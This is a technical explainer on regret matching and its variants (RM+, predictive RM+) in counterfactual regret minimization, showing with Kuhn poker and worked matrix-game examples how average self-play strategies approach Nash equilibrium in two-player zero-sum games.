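# Regret matching and the average strategy: how self-play approximates equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information

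## Games with hidden information, strategies and distance from equilibrium

Regret matching is a rule for choosing actions in a game that is played many times. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the actual play did, then picks actions in proportion to the positive totals. A computer can apply the rule to both sides for thousands of rounds, producing a sequence of strategies for each. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages of these sequences approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by switching alone. The latest strategies are not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium and may keep changing forever.

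Most work on the method concerns games in which the players hide information from each other. Poker is the usual example, and bargaining and some security problems are others. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) runs regret matching at every decision point of a game. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes CFR as the standard solver for games with hidden information.

### Kuhn poker and its game tree

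Real poker is too large to follow by hand. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reduced it to a game with three cards and a single bet that is still a common test case. The cards are now usually a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player antes one chip and draws a card the opponent cannot see. Player 1 then checks, which adds nothing to the stakes, or bets one chip. After a bet, player 2 either folds and loses the ante or calls by matching the chip. After a check, player 2 can also check or bet one chip, and player 1 must answer a bet by folding or calling. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains one chip, or two after a called bet. There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so there are thirty possible plays.

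A game tree shows every possible course of play. Each position (many papers say "history") records everything that has happened so far, including hidden cards. At every position before the end, either a player or chance makes the next move, and chance moves such as the deal follow fixed probabilities. Each end position has a payoff for each player, and in a zero-sum game the two payoffs add up to zero.

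An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. In Kuhn poker, if player 1 holds the Queen, they cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, so they must act the same way in both cases. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player, because each player can face two different decisions with each of the three cards.

Nearly all the theory assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they knew or did earlier in the game. The definition in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) also requires players to remember the order in which they learned information. Without perfect recall, an information set could contain positions that a player had reached by different choices, as though the player had forgotten those choices.

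### Strategies and the probability of reaching a position

A behavioural strategy gives a probability for each action at each of a player's information sets. In Kuhn poker each player has six information sets with two actions each, so six probabilities specify a whole strategy. The player could instead draw a complete plan at random before the first move. Under perfect recall both methods can produce the same play, but the second needs a probability for every plan. Kuhn counted 27 plans for player 1 and 64 for player 2, and the number grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

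Once both players have strategies, every position has a reach probability, the probability that play arrives there. It is the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the way, so it splits into factors according to who made each move:

reach probability = own reach × opponents' reach

A player's own reach at a position is the product of the probabilities of that player's actions leading to it. The opponents' reach is the product of all the other probabilities, including those of chance events. For example, suppose player 1 has the Queen, player 2 has the Jack, player 1 has checked and player 2 has bet. If player 1 always checks a Queen and player 2 bluffs with a Jack one time in three, player 1's own reach is 1. The deal has probability 1/6, so the opponents' reach is 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18.

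The same information set contains a second position, in which player 2 holds the King. If player 2 always bets a King after a check, the opponents' reach there is 1/6, three times that of the first position. Player 1, facing the bet, should therefore put the chance of a King at 3/4. Calling then earns 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, the same as folding, so player 2's rate of bluffing makes player 1 indifferent between the two actions.

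Own reach is 1 in both of these positions. With perfect recall, a player's own reach is the same at every position in an information set because, as Gibson points out, those positions follow the same earlier decisions by that player. Own reach can also be zero. For example, a player 1 who always bets with the King never reaches the decision that follows a check with the King, whatever the opponent does.

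The expected payoff of a pair of strategies is the sum, over all end positions, of the payoff times the reach probability. Player 1's expected payoff is u₁(σ₁, σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies.

### Equilibrium and the value of the game

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither player could earn more by switching alone. Kuhn worked out all the equilibria of his game. The table gives them in modern terms, with one cell for each of the twelve information sets, and γ can be any number from 0 to 1.

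| Card | Player 1 bets at once | Player 1 calls after checking | Player 2 bets after a check | Player 2 calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | γ/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | 1/3 + γ/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Player 2 has a single equilibrium strategy and player 1 has a family of them, so two correct solvers can return different strategies for player 1. At every equilibrium, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. For example, when γ = 0, player 1 always opens with a check. Player 1's expected payoffs, with player 1's card listed first, are then −1 for Jack against Queen, −1 for Jack against King, 2/3 for Queen against Jack, −4/3 for Queen against King, 4/3 for King against Jack and 1 for King against Queen. They add up to −1/3, and dividing by the six equally likely deals gives −1/18.

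That payoff is the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy secures it against any opponent. Let σ₁\* and σ₂\* be the equilibrium strategies and v be player 1's payoff. Player 2 cannot gain by leaving σ₂\*, and because the game is zero-sum, player 1 cannot lose when player 2 does so. Therefore u₁(σ₁\*, σ₂) ≥ v for every σ₂. By the same argument with the players exchanged, σ₂\* holds player 1 to at most v. If another equilibrium has payoff w, then σ₁\* played against player 2's strategy from that equilibrium earns at least v and at most w, so v ≤ w. Exchanging the two equilibria gives w ≤ v, so v = w. It also follows that player 1's strategy from one equilibrium and player 2's strategy from another form an equilibrium together, a property that *Student of Games* (2021) cites as a reason for computing such strategies.

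The guarantee concerns expected payoff, and the game's value can be negative, as it is for player 1 here. Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that, in practice, a player who alternates seats and plays an equilibrium strategy in each cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is.

The guarantee is only defensive, though. If player 2 never bluffs with the Jack but otherwise follows the table, player 1 can earn +1/18 per hand by always betting the King and always folding the Queen to a bet. Yet all of player 1's equilibrium strategies still earn exactly −1/18 per hand when player 2 makes this mistake.

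### Gap and exploitability

A solver that works by approximation needs a measure of how far it still has to go. In an ε-equilibrium neither player can gain more than ε by switching. The gap adds the two possible gains together:

gap = [max u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) − u₁(σ₁, σ₂)] + [max u₂(σ₁, σ₂′) − u₂(σ₁, σ₂)]

The first maximum runs over all strategies σ₁′ of player 1 and the second over all strategies σ₂′ of player 2. Neither bracket can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the two subtracted terms cancel, which leaves the sum of the two best-response payoffs. If the gap is at most ε, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium, but an ε-equilibrium can have a gap of up to 2ε.

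Exploitability is half the gap, or the average amount by which the two strategies fall short of the game value when each faces the opponent strategy that does best against it. If player 1 uses the equilibrium strategy for γ = 0 against the player 2 strategy that never bluffs, player 1 could gain 1/9 by switching and player 2 could gain nothing, so the gap is 1/9 and the exploitability is 1/18.

Papers define "exploitability" differently. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games, calls the gap "NashConv" and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability. Li and Huang also halve it. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) and *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) both use "exploitability" for the full sum, and the 2022 paper also uses that sum to define an ε-equilibrium. A factor-of-two difference between published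 curves may therefore reflect only a difference in definition.

Computing either number requires an exact best response for each player, which normally means traversing the whole game tree. How small the number needs to be depends on the game. In *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues chose a threshold of a thousandth of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. If a strategy's exploitability is below that threshold, playing the best response against it for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would not reliably show that it was beatable.

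Exploitability measures only the worst case. Schmid gives the example of a strong chess program that has one hidden weakness and loses to a single clever line of play. By this measure, it is no better than a program that resigns every game.

### Solving by iteration

A linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find an equilibrium without any learning. This works well for Kuhn poker, but a program with a variable for every complete plan soon becomes too large to solve. Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10⁸⁶ plans, according to Bowling and colleagues. A more compact encoding, the sequence form, avoids that explosion, but efficient solvers for it still need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets. CFR's memory grows only in proportion to that number, which is 3.19 × 10¹⁴ in the hold'em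 game that Bowling and colleagues solved. The time for one CFR iteration is proportional to the size of the game tree, according to *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026).

CFR needs less memory and time per step than linear programming, but linear programming needs fewer steps to reach high precision. *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (2020) reports a way to factor the payoff matrix that brings linear programming's memory use close to CFR's. With this factoring, linear programming outperformed general-purpose versions of the fastest CFR variant of the time.

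The iterative methods here work by self-play. The computer holds a strategy for each player, works out how each did against the other, adjusts them and repeats. This all happens before any real game, and the output is a table of action probabilities to look up during play. Schmid notes that self-play methods differ in how they produce the next strategy and in whether the current or the average strategy should converge. If each player simply switches to a best response to the opponent's last strategy, it's possible that neither the current nor the average strategy converges to equilibrium. Schmid gives a game with two actions per player in which such players cycle between strategies. Each ends up using both actions equally often, although the equilibrium puts probability 2/3 on one of them.

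A better rule needs some account of past mistakes, and regret supplies it. Let σ₁ᵗ and σ₂ᵗ be the strategies at iteration t. Player 1's regret after T iterations is

R₁(T) = max over σ₁′ of Σₜ [u₁(σ₁′, σ₂ᵗ) − u₁(σ₁ᵗ, σ₂ᵗ)]

or in words, how much more player 1 would have earned over all T iterations with the best single fixed strategy, given what the opponent did. Regret is a total. Dividing it by T gives average regret, which is what Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, the paper that introduced CFR, take as their basic quantity.

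Regret is a modest standard because it compares a player's score only with what a single action, repeated every round, would have earned. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock, then paper, then scissors, and wins all three rounds at one point each. Any single action repeated three times would have broken even, so the loser's regret is 3. A player who knew each move in advance would have won three points, but measuring against that score would give 6. Against the same three moves, a player who won every round would have a regret of −3.

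If neither strategy ever changes, a player's average regret is that player's part of the gap. Against the player 2 who never bluffs, a player 1 who sticks to the equilibrium strategy for γ = 0 builds up 1/9 of a chip of regret per iteration, or about 11 chips after 100 iterations. In self-play both strategies keep changing, and neither player knows what the other will do next. Zinkevich and colleagues call an algorithm regret minimizing if its average regret goes to zero regardless of the opponent's sequence of strategies.

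## How regret matching turns regrets into a current strategy

Regret matching (RM) meets that standard. This is easiest to see in a single decision that a player faces repeatedly, with no game tree around it. At iteration t, the player chooses a probability σᵗ(a) for each action a, then learns vᵗ(a), the action's value in that iteration. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, vᵗ(rock) is the expected payoff of rock against the opponent's strategy at iteration t. The player needs the values of all the actions, even those they gave no probability. In self-play, the computer can calculate these values because it has both players' strategies.

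### The update rule

The instantaneous regret for an action is its value minus what the player's strategy earned in the same iteration:

rᵗ(a) = vᵗ(a) − Σ_b σᵗ(b) vᵗ(b)

RM adds this to a running total for the action, Rᵗ(a) = Rᵗ⁻¹(a) + rᵗ(a), which starts at zero. The next strategy ignores the negative totals and divides the probability among the other actions in proportion to their totals:

σᵗ⁺¹(a) = [Rᵗ(a)]⁺ / Σ_b [Rᵗ(b)]⁺

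Here [x]⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. If no total is positive, the player gives every action the same probability.

Suppose the total regrets for three actions are 3, −1 and 1. The positive parts are 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 4, so the next strategy is (0.75, 0, 0.25). Suppose the three actions then turn out to be worth 0, 2 and 4. The strategy's expected value was 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the instantaneous regrets are −1, 1 and 3, and the new totals are 2, 0 and 4. The strategy after that is (1/3, 0, 2/3). The player has shifted towards the third action but still plays the first with probability 1/3, although it was the worst action in this iteration.

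The player needs the uniform strategy only until one action's total regret becomes positive. Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018) prove in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* that at least one total will then be positive in every later iteration. The instantaneous regrets, weighted by the probabilities the player used, always average to zero. So if one action played with positive probability has negative instantaneous regret, another must have positive instantaneous regret.

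RM spreads probability over every action with positive regret, which prevents an opponent from exploiting a predictable choice. If the player instead always chose the action with the largest total regret, an opponent who could predict that choice could keep average regret from shrinking. Suppose there are two actions, and in every iteration the one the player is about to choose is worth 0 and the other is worth 1. After T iterations the player has earned nothing, while the values of the two actions add up to T, so always playing one of them would have earned at least T/2. The player's average regret is therefore at least one half, however large T is.

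### Why total regret grows slowly

The largest of the totals Rᵀ(a) is the player's regret after T iterations, because no fixed mixture of actions can beat the best single one. Under RM it is at most

Δ√(|A|T)

where |A| is the number of actions and Δ is the payoff range, the most by which the values of two actions can differ in one iteration. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, write out a short proof for a close variant of RM, and the same algebra works for RM itself. It keeps track of one number, the squared length of the positive part of the totals:

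Lᵗ = Σ_a ([Rᵗ(a)]⁺)²

In the example above, this number was 3² + 0² + 1² = 10 before the iteration and 2² + 0² + 4² = 20 after it.

The proof starts from the fact that the instantaneous regrets, weighted by the player's probabilities, add up to zero. This follows from the definition: Σ_a σᵗ(a) rᵗ(a) is what the strategy earned minus what the strategy earned. RM's probabilities are proportional to the positive parts of the totals, so it is also true that

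Σ_a [Rᵗ⁻¹(a)]⁺ rᵗ(a) = 0

The new regret vector is at right angles to the positive part of the old totals. In the example, their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 0. If no total was positive, every term of the sum is zero, so the player may use any strategy.

Next, the positive part of a new total is never larger in size than the old positive part plus the new regret. Squaring and adding over the actions gives

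Lᵗ ≤ Σ_a ([Rᵗ⁻¹(a)]⁺ + rᵗ(a))² = Lᵗ⁻¹ + 2 Σ_a [Rᵗ⁻¹(a)]⁺ rᵗ(a) + Σ_a rᵗ(a)²

The middle term is zero. The strategy's payoff lies between the lowest and highest action values, so no instantaneous regret exceeds Δ in size, and the last term is at most |A|Δ². The squared length therefore grows by at most |A|Δ² per iteration and is at most |A|Δ²T after T iterations. No action's total regret can exceed the vector's length, so each total is at most Δ√(|A|T).

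Total regret can still grow without limit, but no faster than in proportion to √T, so average regret is at most Δ√|A|/√T, which goes to zero as T grows. In rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, Δ is 2 and |A| is 3, so average regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.01 after 120,000 iterations. Halving this bound takes four times as many iterations.

The argument holds however the values are chosen, whether by a fixed opponent, another learner, or an adversary who sees the player's probabilities first. Self-play needs this generality because each player's opponent is also learning. When both players have low average regret in a zero-sum game, their average strategies are close to equilibrium.

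Some other rules have better regret bounds than RM. *Lecture Note 4* (Kroer, 2020) compares RM with Hedge, which weights each action by an exponential function of its total payoff. Hedge's regret bound grows like √(T log|A|), and RM's like √(T|A|). With a thousand actions, √|A| is about 32 and √(log|A|) about 2.6, so the difference between the bounds can be large. A poker player usually chooses among only a few actions, which makes the difference much smaller.

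### Origins in Blackwell's theorem

The right-angle argument goes back to Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). In his setting, a player receives a list of numbers each round instead of a single payoff, and wants the average list to approach some target set whatever the opponent does. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Blackwell proved that the player can approach a convex target exactly when, for every half-space that contains the target, some strategy keeps the expected list inside that half-space against every opponent action.

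The proof gives a procedure. When the average payoff lies outside the target, the player finds the target's nearest point and draws a boundary through it, perpendicular to the line between that point and the average. The player then chooses a strategy that keeps the next payoff on the target's side of the boundary, which moves the average closer to the target.

RM is Blackwell's procedure applied to regret. The list of payoffs is the list of instantaneous regrets, and the target is the set of lists with no positive entry. Replacing every positive total regret with zero gives the nearest point in the target. Subtracting that point from the current totals leaves their positive part, so the player needs a strategy whose next regrets have no component in that direction. Kroer shows that playing each action in proportion to the positive part of its total regret achieves this exactly, whatever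 the action values turn out to be.

Zinkevich and colleagues point out that Blackwell's original result concerned actions drawn at random and gave a probabilistic guarantee. A solver that computes expected values from the whole strategy does not sample the player's actions, so the bound above holds with certainty.

### Hart and Mas-Colell's two procedures

The name "regret matching" comes from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). Game solvers use a different rule from the procedure in its title, although the two are easy to confuse.

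Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure tracks regret for swaps. For every pair of actions j and k, the player calculates how much more they would have earned by playing k every time they played j. After playing j, the player switches to each k that has positive average regret with a probability proportional to that regret, and repeats j with the remaining probability. A constant scales the switching probabilities down so that there is always some chance of repeating j. Hart and Mas-Colell show that this inertia is needed using a game in which two players want to match each other's choice. If both players always switched when they saw a better action, they could mismatch, both switch, and keep mismatching forever.

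When every player follows this procedure, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, whatever the number of players or the payoffs. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action, and no player can gain by deviating alone. The set includes every Nash equilibrium, along with many distributions that are not Nash equilibria.

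The rule that solvers use appears later in the same paper, as a "particularly simple procedure" based on Blackwell's theorem. It tracks ordinary regret, so it needs one total per action instead of one per ordered pair of actions. Hart and Mas-Colell state that its average regret vanishes however the opponents play. Hannan had already proved in 1957 that a different procedure could achieve this.

Swap regret is the more demanding measure. Suppose a player who played only a and b would have gained 2 by replacing every a with c, and lost 2 by replacing every b with c. Their regret for c is zero, but their regret for not swapping a for c is 2. In two-player zero-sum games, the simpler measure is enough to approximate a Nash equilibrium. Tammelin and colleagues cite Blackwell for the simpler rule, while many later papers cite Hart and Mas-Colell.

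### Regret matching+

RM ignores negative totals when it sets the probabilities, but it keeps them in memory. An action that does badly for a long time builds up a large negative total, and it must work this off before RM will play it again. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, introduced a variant, regret matching+ (RM+), that resets negative totals to zero after every iteration:

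Qᵗ(a) = [Qᵗ⁻¹(a) + rᵗ(a)]⁺

The next strategy is proportional to the stored totals Qᵗ(a), and uniform if they are all zero.

The difference shows when a bad action becomes good, as often happens in self-play. Suppose action A is always worth 0, while action B is worth −1 for the first 100 iterations and +1 from then on. Both rules start with equal probabilities, earn −0.5 on the first iteration, and then play only A through iteration 100. At that point, RM has a total regret of 0.5 for A and −99.5 for B. B's total then rises by 1 per iteration and is not positive until the end of iteration 200. RM therefore plays A for 100 iterations in which B would have earned 1 each time.

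After the first 100 iterations, RM+ has a total of 0.5 for A and 0 for B. One good result for B in iteration 101 raises B's total to 1, so RM+ plays B with probability 2/3 in iteration 102. From iteration 103 on, it plays only B.

RM's ordinary regret stays low despite its delay. After 200 iterations, A and B have both earned zero and RM has earned −0.5, so its regret is only 0.5. RM+ has earned about 98, so its regret is about −98. To capture the difference, Tammelin and colleagues use tracking regret, which compares the player with alternatives that may change action up to k − 1 times. They prove that RM+ keeps tracking regret below kΔ√(|A|T). RM's tracking regret can grow in proportion to T even against an alternative that changes action once, as it does here if the change always comes halfway through the run.

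For ordinary regret, RM+ has the same bound as RM. Resetting a negative total to zero can only raise it, so Qᵗ(a) is never less than the true regret Rᵗ(a). The earlier proof works with Q in place of the positive part of R, and any upper bound on Q is also an upper bound on regret.

The worst-case bound therefore does not explain why RM+ is so much faster in practice. Tammelin and colleagues compared CFR with CFR+, which replaces RM with RM+, updates the players in turn, and gives later strategies more weight in the average. On ten random games with 1,000 actions per player, CFR took 510 iterations to reduce exploitability to 0.001, and CFR+ took 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, while CFR did not reach it within 10,000. These figures reflect all three changes, but replacing RM with RM+ helped on its own in Rhode Island hold'em, a small synthetic poker game.

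RM+ keeps large positive regret totals just as long as RM does, which can slow it down. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) reports that CFR+ does relatively poorly in games where some actions are very bad mistakes. For example, suppose three actions are always worth 1, 0 and −1,000. The first strategy is uniform and earns −333, which leaves the first two actions with totals of 334 and 333. RM+ never plays the third action again, but it plays the other two almost equally at first and takes about 470 more iterations to stop playing the second. RM is just as slow here because the totals that cause the delay are positive.

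### No learning rate, and no effect from the units of payoff

Unlike many learning rules, RM and RM+ have no learning rate, or step size, to set how much new results change the strategy. Multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies every instantaneous regret and every total by 100, and the factor cancels when the rule divides by the sum. For example, totals of 3, −1 and 1 chips give the same strategy as totals of 300, −100 and 100 cents. This still holds when negative totals are reset, because changing the unit doesn't change a total's sign. Adding a constant to the values of all the actions also leaves the regrets unchanged, because the strategy's earnings rise by the same amount.

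Unlike regret matching, Hedge is sensitive to the scale of the regrets. With a learning rate of 1, it turns totals of 3, −1 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. If the same totals are expressed in cents, it puts practically all the probability on the first action unless the learning rate is divided by 100. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes the lack of tuning as a central practical advantage of the RM family. This matters most in CFR, where the stakes can vary greatly between information sets and each would otherwise need its own learning rate.

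However, the payoff scale must stay the same throughout a run, because scaling up the payoffs of only some iterations would give those iterations more influence on the regret totals.

### The link to standard online optimization

Follow-the-regularized-leader and online mirror descent are the two most common methods for making repeated choices under changing payoffs. Follow-the-regularized-leader picks the point with the best total payoff so far, after subtracting a penalty for extreme points. Mirror descent uses only the latest result and penalizes distance from its previous point. Both need a step size η. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) proves that follow-the-regularized-leader produces RM and mirror descent produces RM+ when they are used to choose the direction in Blackwell's procedure rather than the strategy itself.

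The calculation is short. A direction is a list of non-negative numbers θ(a), one per action, and the player's strategy is that list divided by its sum. With a squared penalty, follow-the-regularized-leader chooses the θ that maximizes

Σ_a Rᵗ(a) θ(a) − (1/2η) Σ_a θ(a)²

The solution is θ(a) = η[Rᵗ(a)]⁺, which is RM's positive part multiplied by η. Mirror descent instead maximizes

Σ_a rᵗ(a) θ(a) − (1/2η) Σ_a (θ(a) − θ_old(a))²

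and the solution is θ(a) = [θ_old(a) + ηrᵗ(a)]⁺, which is the RM+ update multiplied by η. In both cases η disappears when the player divides by the sum, so every step size gives the same strategies.

Farina and colleagues find it surprising that RM+ corresponds to a standard method, since Tammelin arrived at it as a heuristic. When the two general methods choose strategies directly, follow-the-regularized-leader seems to do better, yet RM, which corresponds to it, is much slower than RM+.

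### Predictive regret matching+

Both general methods have versions that use a guess about the next payoffs, and the link carries these over to regret matching. Predictive RM+ stores the same kind of totals Q as RM+. Before choosing a strategy, it takes a guess mᵗ(a) for the value of each action and turns the guesses into predicted regrets:

pᵗ(a) = mᵗ(a) − Σ_b σᵗ⁻¹(b) mᵗ(b)

It then plays in proportion to [Qᵗ⁻¹(a) + pᵗ(a)]⁺. Once the real values are known, it discards the prediction and updates Q with the real regrets, as RM+ does. The prediction uses the previous strategy because the new one has not been computed yet.

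The usual guess is that the last values will repeat, so the predicted regrets equal the latest instantaneous regrets. The latest regrets therefore count twice in choosing the next strategy but only once in the stored totals. The table shows all three rules applied to the earlier example. The player has just used the strategy (0.75, 0, 0.25), and the resulting regrets are −1, 1 and 3. Before these are added, the totals are 3, −1 and 1 for RM and 3, 0 and 1 for the other two rules.

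| Rule | New stored totals | Numbers that set the strategy | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM | 2, 0, 4 | 2, 0, 4 | 0.33, 0, 0.67 |
| RM+ | 2, 1, 4 | 2, 1, 4 | 0.29, 0.14, 0.57 |
| Predictive RM+ | 2, 1, 4 | 1, 2, 7 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 |

Farina and colleagues prove that the regret of predictive RM+ is at most

√2 × √(Σₜ Σ_a (rᵗ(a) − pᵗ(a))²)

so it depends on the errors in the predictions and not on the size of the payoffs. With useless predictions, regret can still grow like √T. If the errors shrink quickly enough, it stays below a fixed limit. Perfect guesses about the values do not quite make the errors zero, because the strategy can change between the prediction and the result.

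In experiments on 18 games, CFR with predictive RM+ was usually much faster than earlier variants. On Battleship and a pursuit-evasion game, it was ahead by three to six orders of magnitude after 500 iterations. It did less well on poker, where discounted CFR, which gradually reduces the weight of old regrets, was fastest on Leduc hold'em and on an endgame from real no-limit play. The predictions were less accurate in the poker endgame than in the games where predictive RM+ did best.

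Nguyen and colleagues place RM+ and predictive RM+ in one family by multiplying the predicted regrets by a fixed number λ, which is 0 for RM+ and 1 for predictive RM+. They study λ = 1/2 in particular. Most fast solvers update the two players in turn, and a bound on one player's regret does not determine how the pair behaves under such updates. Nguyen and colleagues report that predictive RM+ with these updates has no known general guarantee of convergence, even for the average strategies in a simple matrix game.

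## Why low regret makes the average, not the latest strategy, close to equilibrium

RM's regret bound covers one player at a time. When two players learn against each other in a zero-sum game, their regrets together determine how far their average strategies are from equilibrium:

gap of (σ̄₁, σ̄₂) = [R₁(T) + R₂(T)] / T

Here σ̄₁ and σ̄₂ are plain averages, so an action's probability in σ̄₁ is the mean of its probabilities in player 1's T strategies. Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, calls this result a well-known folk theorem. The proof below is for a matrix game, in which player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column without seeing that choice, and the entry in that row and column is the amount player 2 pays player 1. For game trees, the average must be defined more carefully.

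### The proof

The regrets of the two players are

R₁(T) = max over σ₁′ of Σₜ u₁(σ₁′, σ₂ᵗ) − Σₜ u₁(σ₁ᵗ, σ₂ᵗ)

R₂(T) = max over σ₂′ of Σₜ u₂(σ₁ᵗ, σ₂′) − Σₜ u₂(σ₁ᵗ, σ₂ᵗ)

The second sum in each line is what the player actually earned. In a zero-sum game u₂ = −u₁, so adding the two lines cancels these payoffs in every iteration:

R₁(T) + R₂(T) = max over σ₁′ of Σₜ u₁(σ₁′, σ₂ᵗ) + max over σ₂′ of Σₜ u₂(σ₁ᵗ, σ₂′)

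The cancellation requires that the game be zero-sum and that both players' regrets be measured on the same pairs of strategies, as they are with simultaneous updates. With alternating updates, the two players measure their regrets on different pairs. This leaves a remainder, so the average strategies may not be close to equilibrium even when both regrets are low.

The next step uses the fact that payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities. If player 1 holds σ₁′ fixed, the total payoff against T different opponent strategies is the same as the payoff from playing T times against their average:

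Σₜ u₁(σ₁′, σ₂ᵗ) = T × u₁(σ₁′, σ̄₂)

For example, suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock for 50 rounds and then scissors for 50. Any fixed strategy has the same expected total against this opponent as against one who mixes rock and scissors equally in all 100 rounds. Since this is true of every σ₁′, the best fixed strategy against the whole sequence is also a best response to the average. The same applies to player 2, so dividing by T gives

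[R₁(T) + R₂(T)] / T = max over σ₁′ of u₁(σ₁′, σ̄₂) + max over σ₂′ of u₂(σ̄₁, σ₂′)

In a zero-sum game, the gap is the sum of the two best-response payoffs, so the right-hand side is the gap of the average strategies. The textbook *AI, Games, and Markets* gives the same proof in the other direction. It starts from T times the gap, then adds and subtracts the payoffs the players earned, which splits the expression into two regrets.

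The proof does not depend on how the players chose their strategies, so the result holds for RM, RM+, Hedge or any other rule. The proof also shows that the sum of the two regrets is never negative, because a gap cannot be negative. If one player's regret is −98, as RM+'s was in the example of a bad action that became good, an opponent in a zero-sum game must have a regret of at least 98.

### Four rounds by hand

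Consider a game with these payoffs to the row player:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 2 | −1 |
| Second row | −1 | 1 |

If the row player picks the first row with probability p, they earn 3p − 1 against the first column and 1 − 2p against the second. Both equal 1/5 at p = 2/5. That is the most the row player can guarantee, so the value of the game is 1/5. By the same calculation, the column player's equilibrium strategy also puts probability 2/5 on the first column.

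Suppose both players use RM with simultaneous updates, starting from zero regrets. For each round, the table shows the probability each player gives to their first action, their total regrets for the first and second actions after the round, the gap for the strategies used, and the gap for the average strategies so far.

| Round | Row player's probability | Column player's probability | Row player's total regrets | Column player's total regrets | Gap of current pair | Gap of averages |
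|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25, 1.75 | −3.25, 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | −1.5, 2 | −1.875, 0.25 | 1.625 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −3.5, 2 | 0.125, 0.25 | 2 | 0.5625 |

In round 2, for example, the row player plays the first row and the column player plays the second column. The row player loses 1 and would have won 1 with the second row, so the row player's instantaneous regrets are 0 and 2. The column player wins 1 and would have lost 2 with the first column, so the column player's are −3 and 0. Adding these to the totals from round 1 gives the second line of the table. The row player's totals are now 0.25 and 1.75, so in round 3 they play the first row with probability 0.25/2 = 0.125.

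After four rounds, the row player's average probability for the first action is (0.5 + 1 + 0.125 + 0)/4 = 0.40625, and the column player's is 0.5/4 = 0.125. Against the column player's average, the second row earns 0.75 and the first row loses 0.625. Against the row player's average, the column player's best response is the second column, which holds the row player to 0.1875. The gap is therefore 0.75 − 0.1875 = 0.5625. It also equals the sum of the two players' largest total regrets, 2 and 0.25, divided by the four rounds. The current pair of strategies has a gap of 2.

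The row player's average strategy is already good, since it guarantees 0.1875 in a game worth 0.2, while the column player's average is poor because it lets the row player earn 0.75. The row player still has the higher regret, because a player's regret depends on how much a fixed strategy could have won against the opponent's play. The row player's regret of 2 therefore mostly reflects a weakness in the column player's average.

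The gap of the averages can rise from one round to the next. If the run continues, the gap rises to about 0.69 after round 5 and falls to about 0.58 after round 6. The current pair of strategies in round 6 has a gap of 3, the largest possible in this game.

### From regret to an approximate equilibrium

If each player's average regret is at most ε, the gap of the average strategies is at most 2ε, so the averages form a 2ε-equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues state the theorem this way. Gibson's version uses total regret instead of average regret, which is also correct but is a much stronger assumption than the proof needs. Exploitability is half the gap, so it is at most ε.

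The worked run shows why the factor of two is needed. After four rounds, the average regrets are 0.5 and 0.0625. But the row player could gain about 0.559, more than either average regret, by switching from their average strategy to the second row. The column player could gain about 0.004. The two gains add up to the sum of the average regrets, although neither matches that player's own average regret.

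The row player earned 0.25 per round on average during the run, but would earn only about 0.191 if both players used their average strategies. The two values differ because payoff is linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed, but not in both at once. This does not affect the proof, because the payoffs from actual play cancel before any averaging.

RM's bound on total regret now gives a rate of convergence. If both players have |A| actions and a payoff range of Δ, each total regret is at most Δ√(|A|T), so

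gap of (σ̄₁, σ̄₂) ≤ 2Δ√|A| / √T

In the worked game, Δ is 3 and |A| is 2, so the bound is about 8.49/√T. After four iterations it is 4.24, which is uninformative because no pair of strategies in this game has a gap above 3. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes 720,000 iterations. These are worst-case figures, and in the run the gap after four iterations was less than a seventh of the bound.

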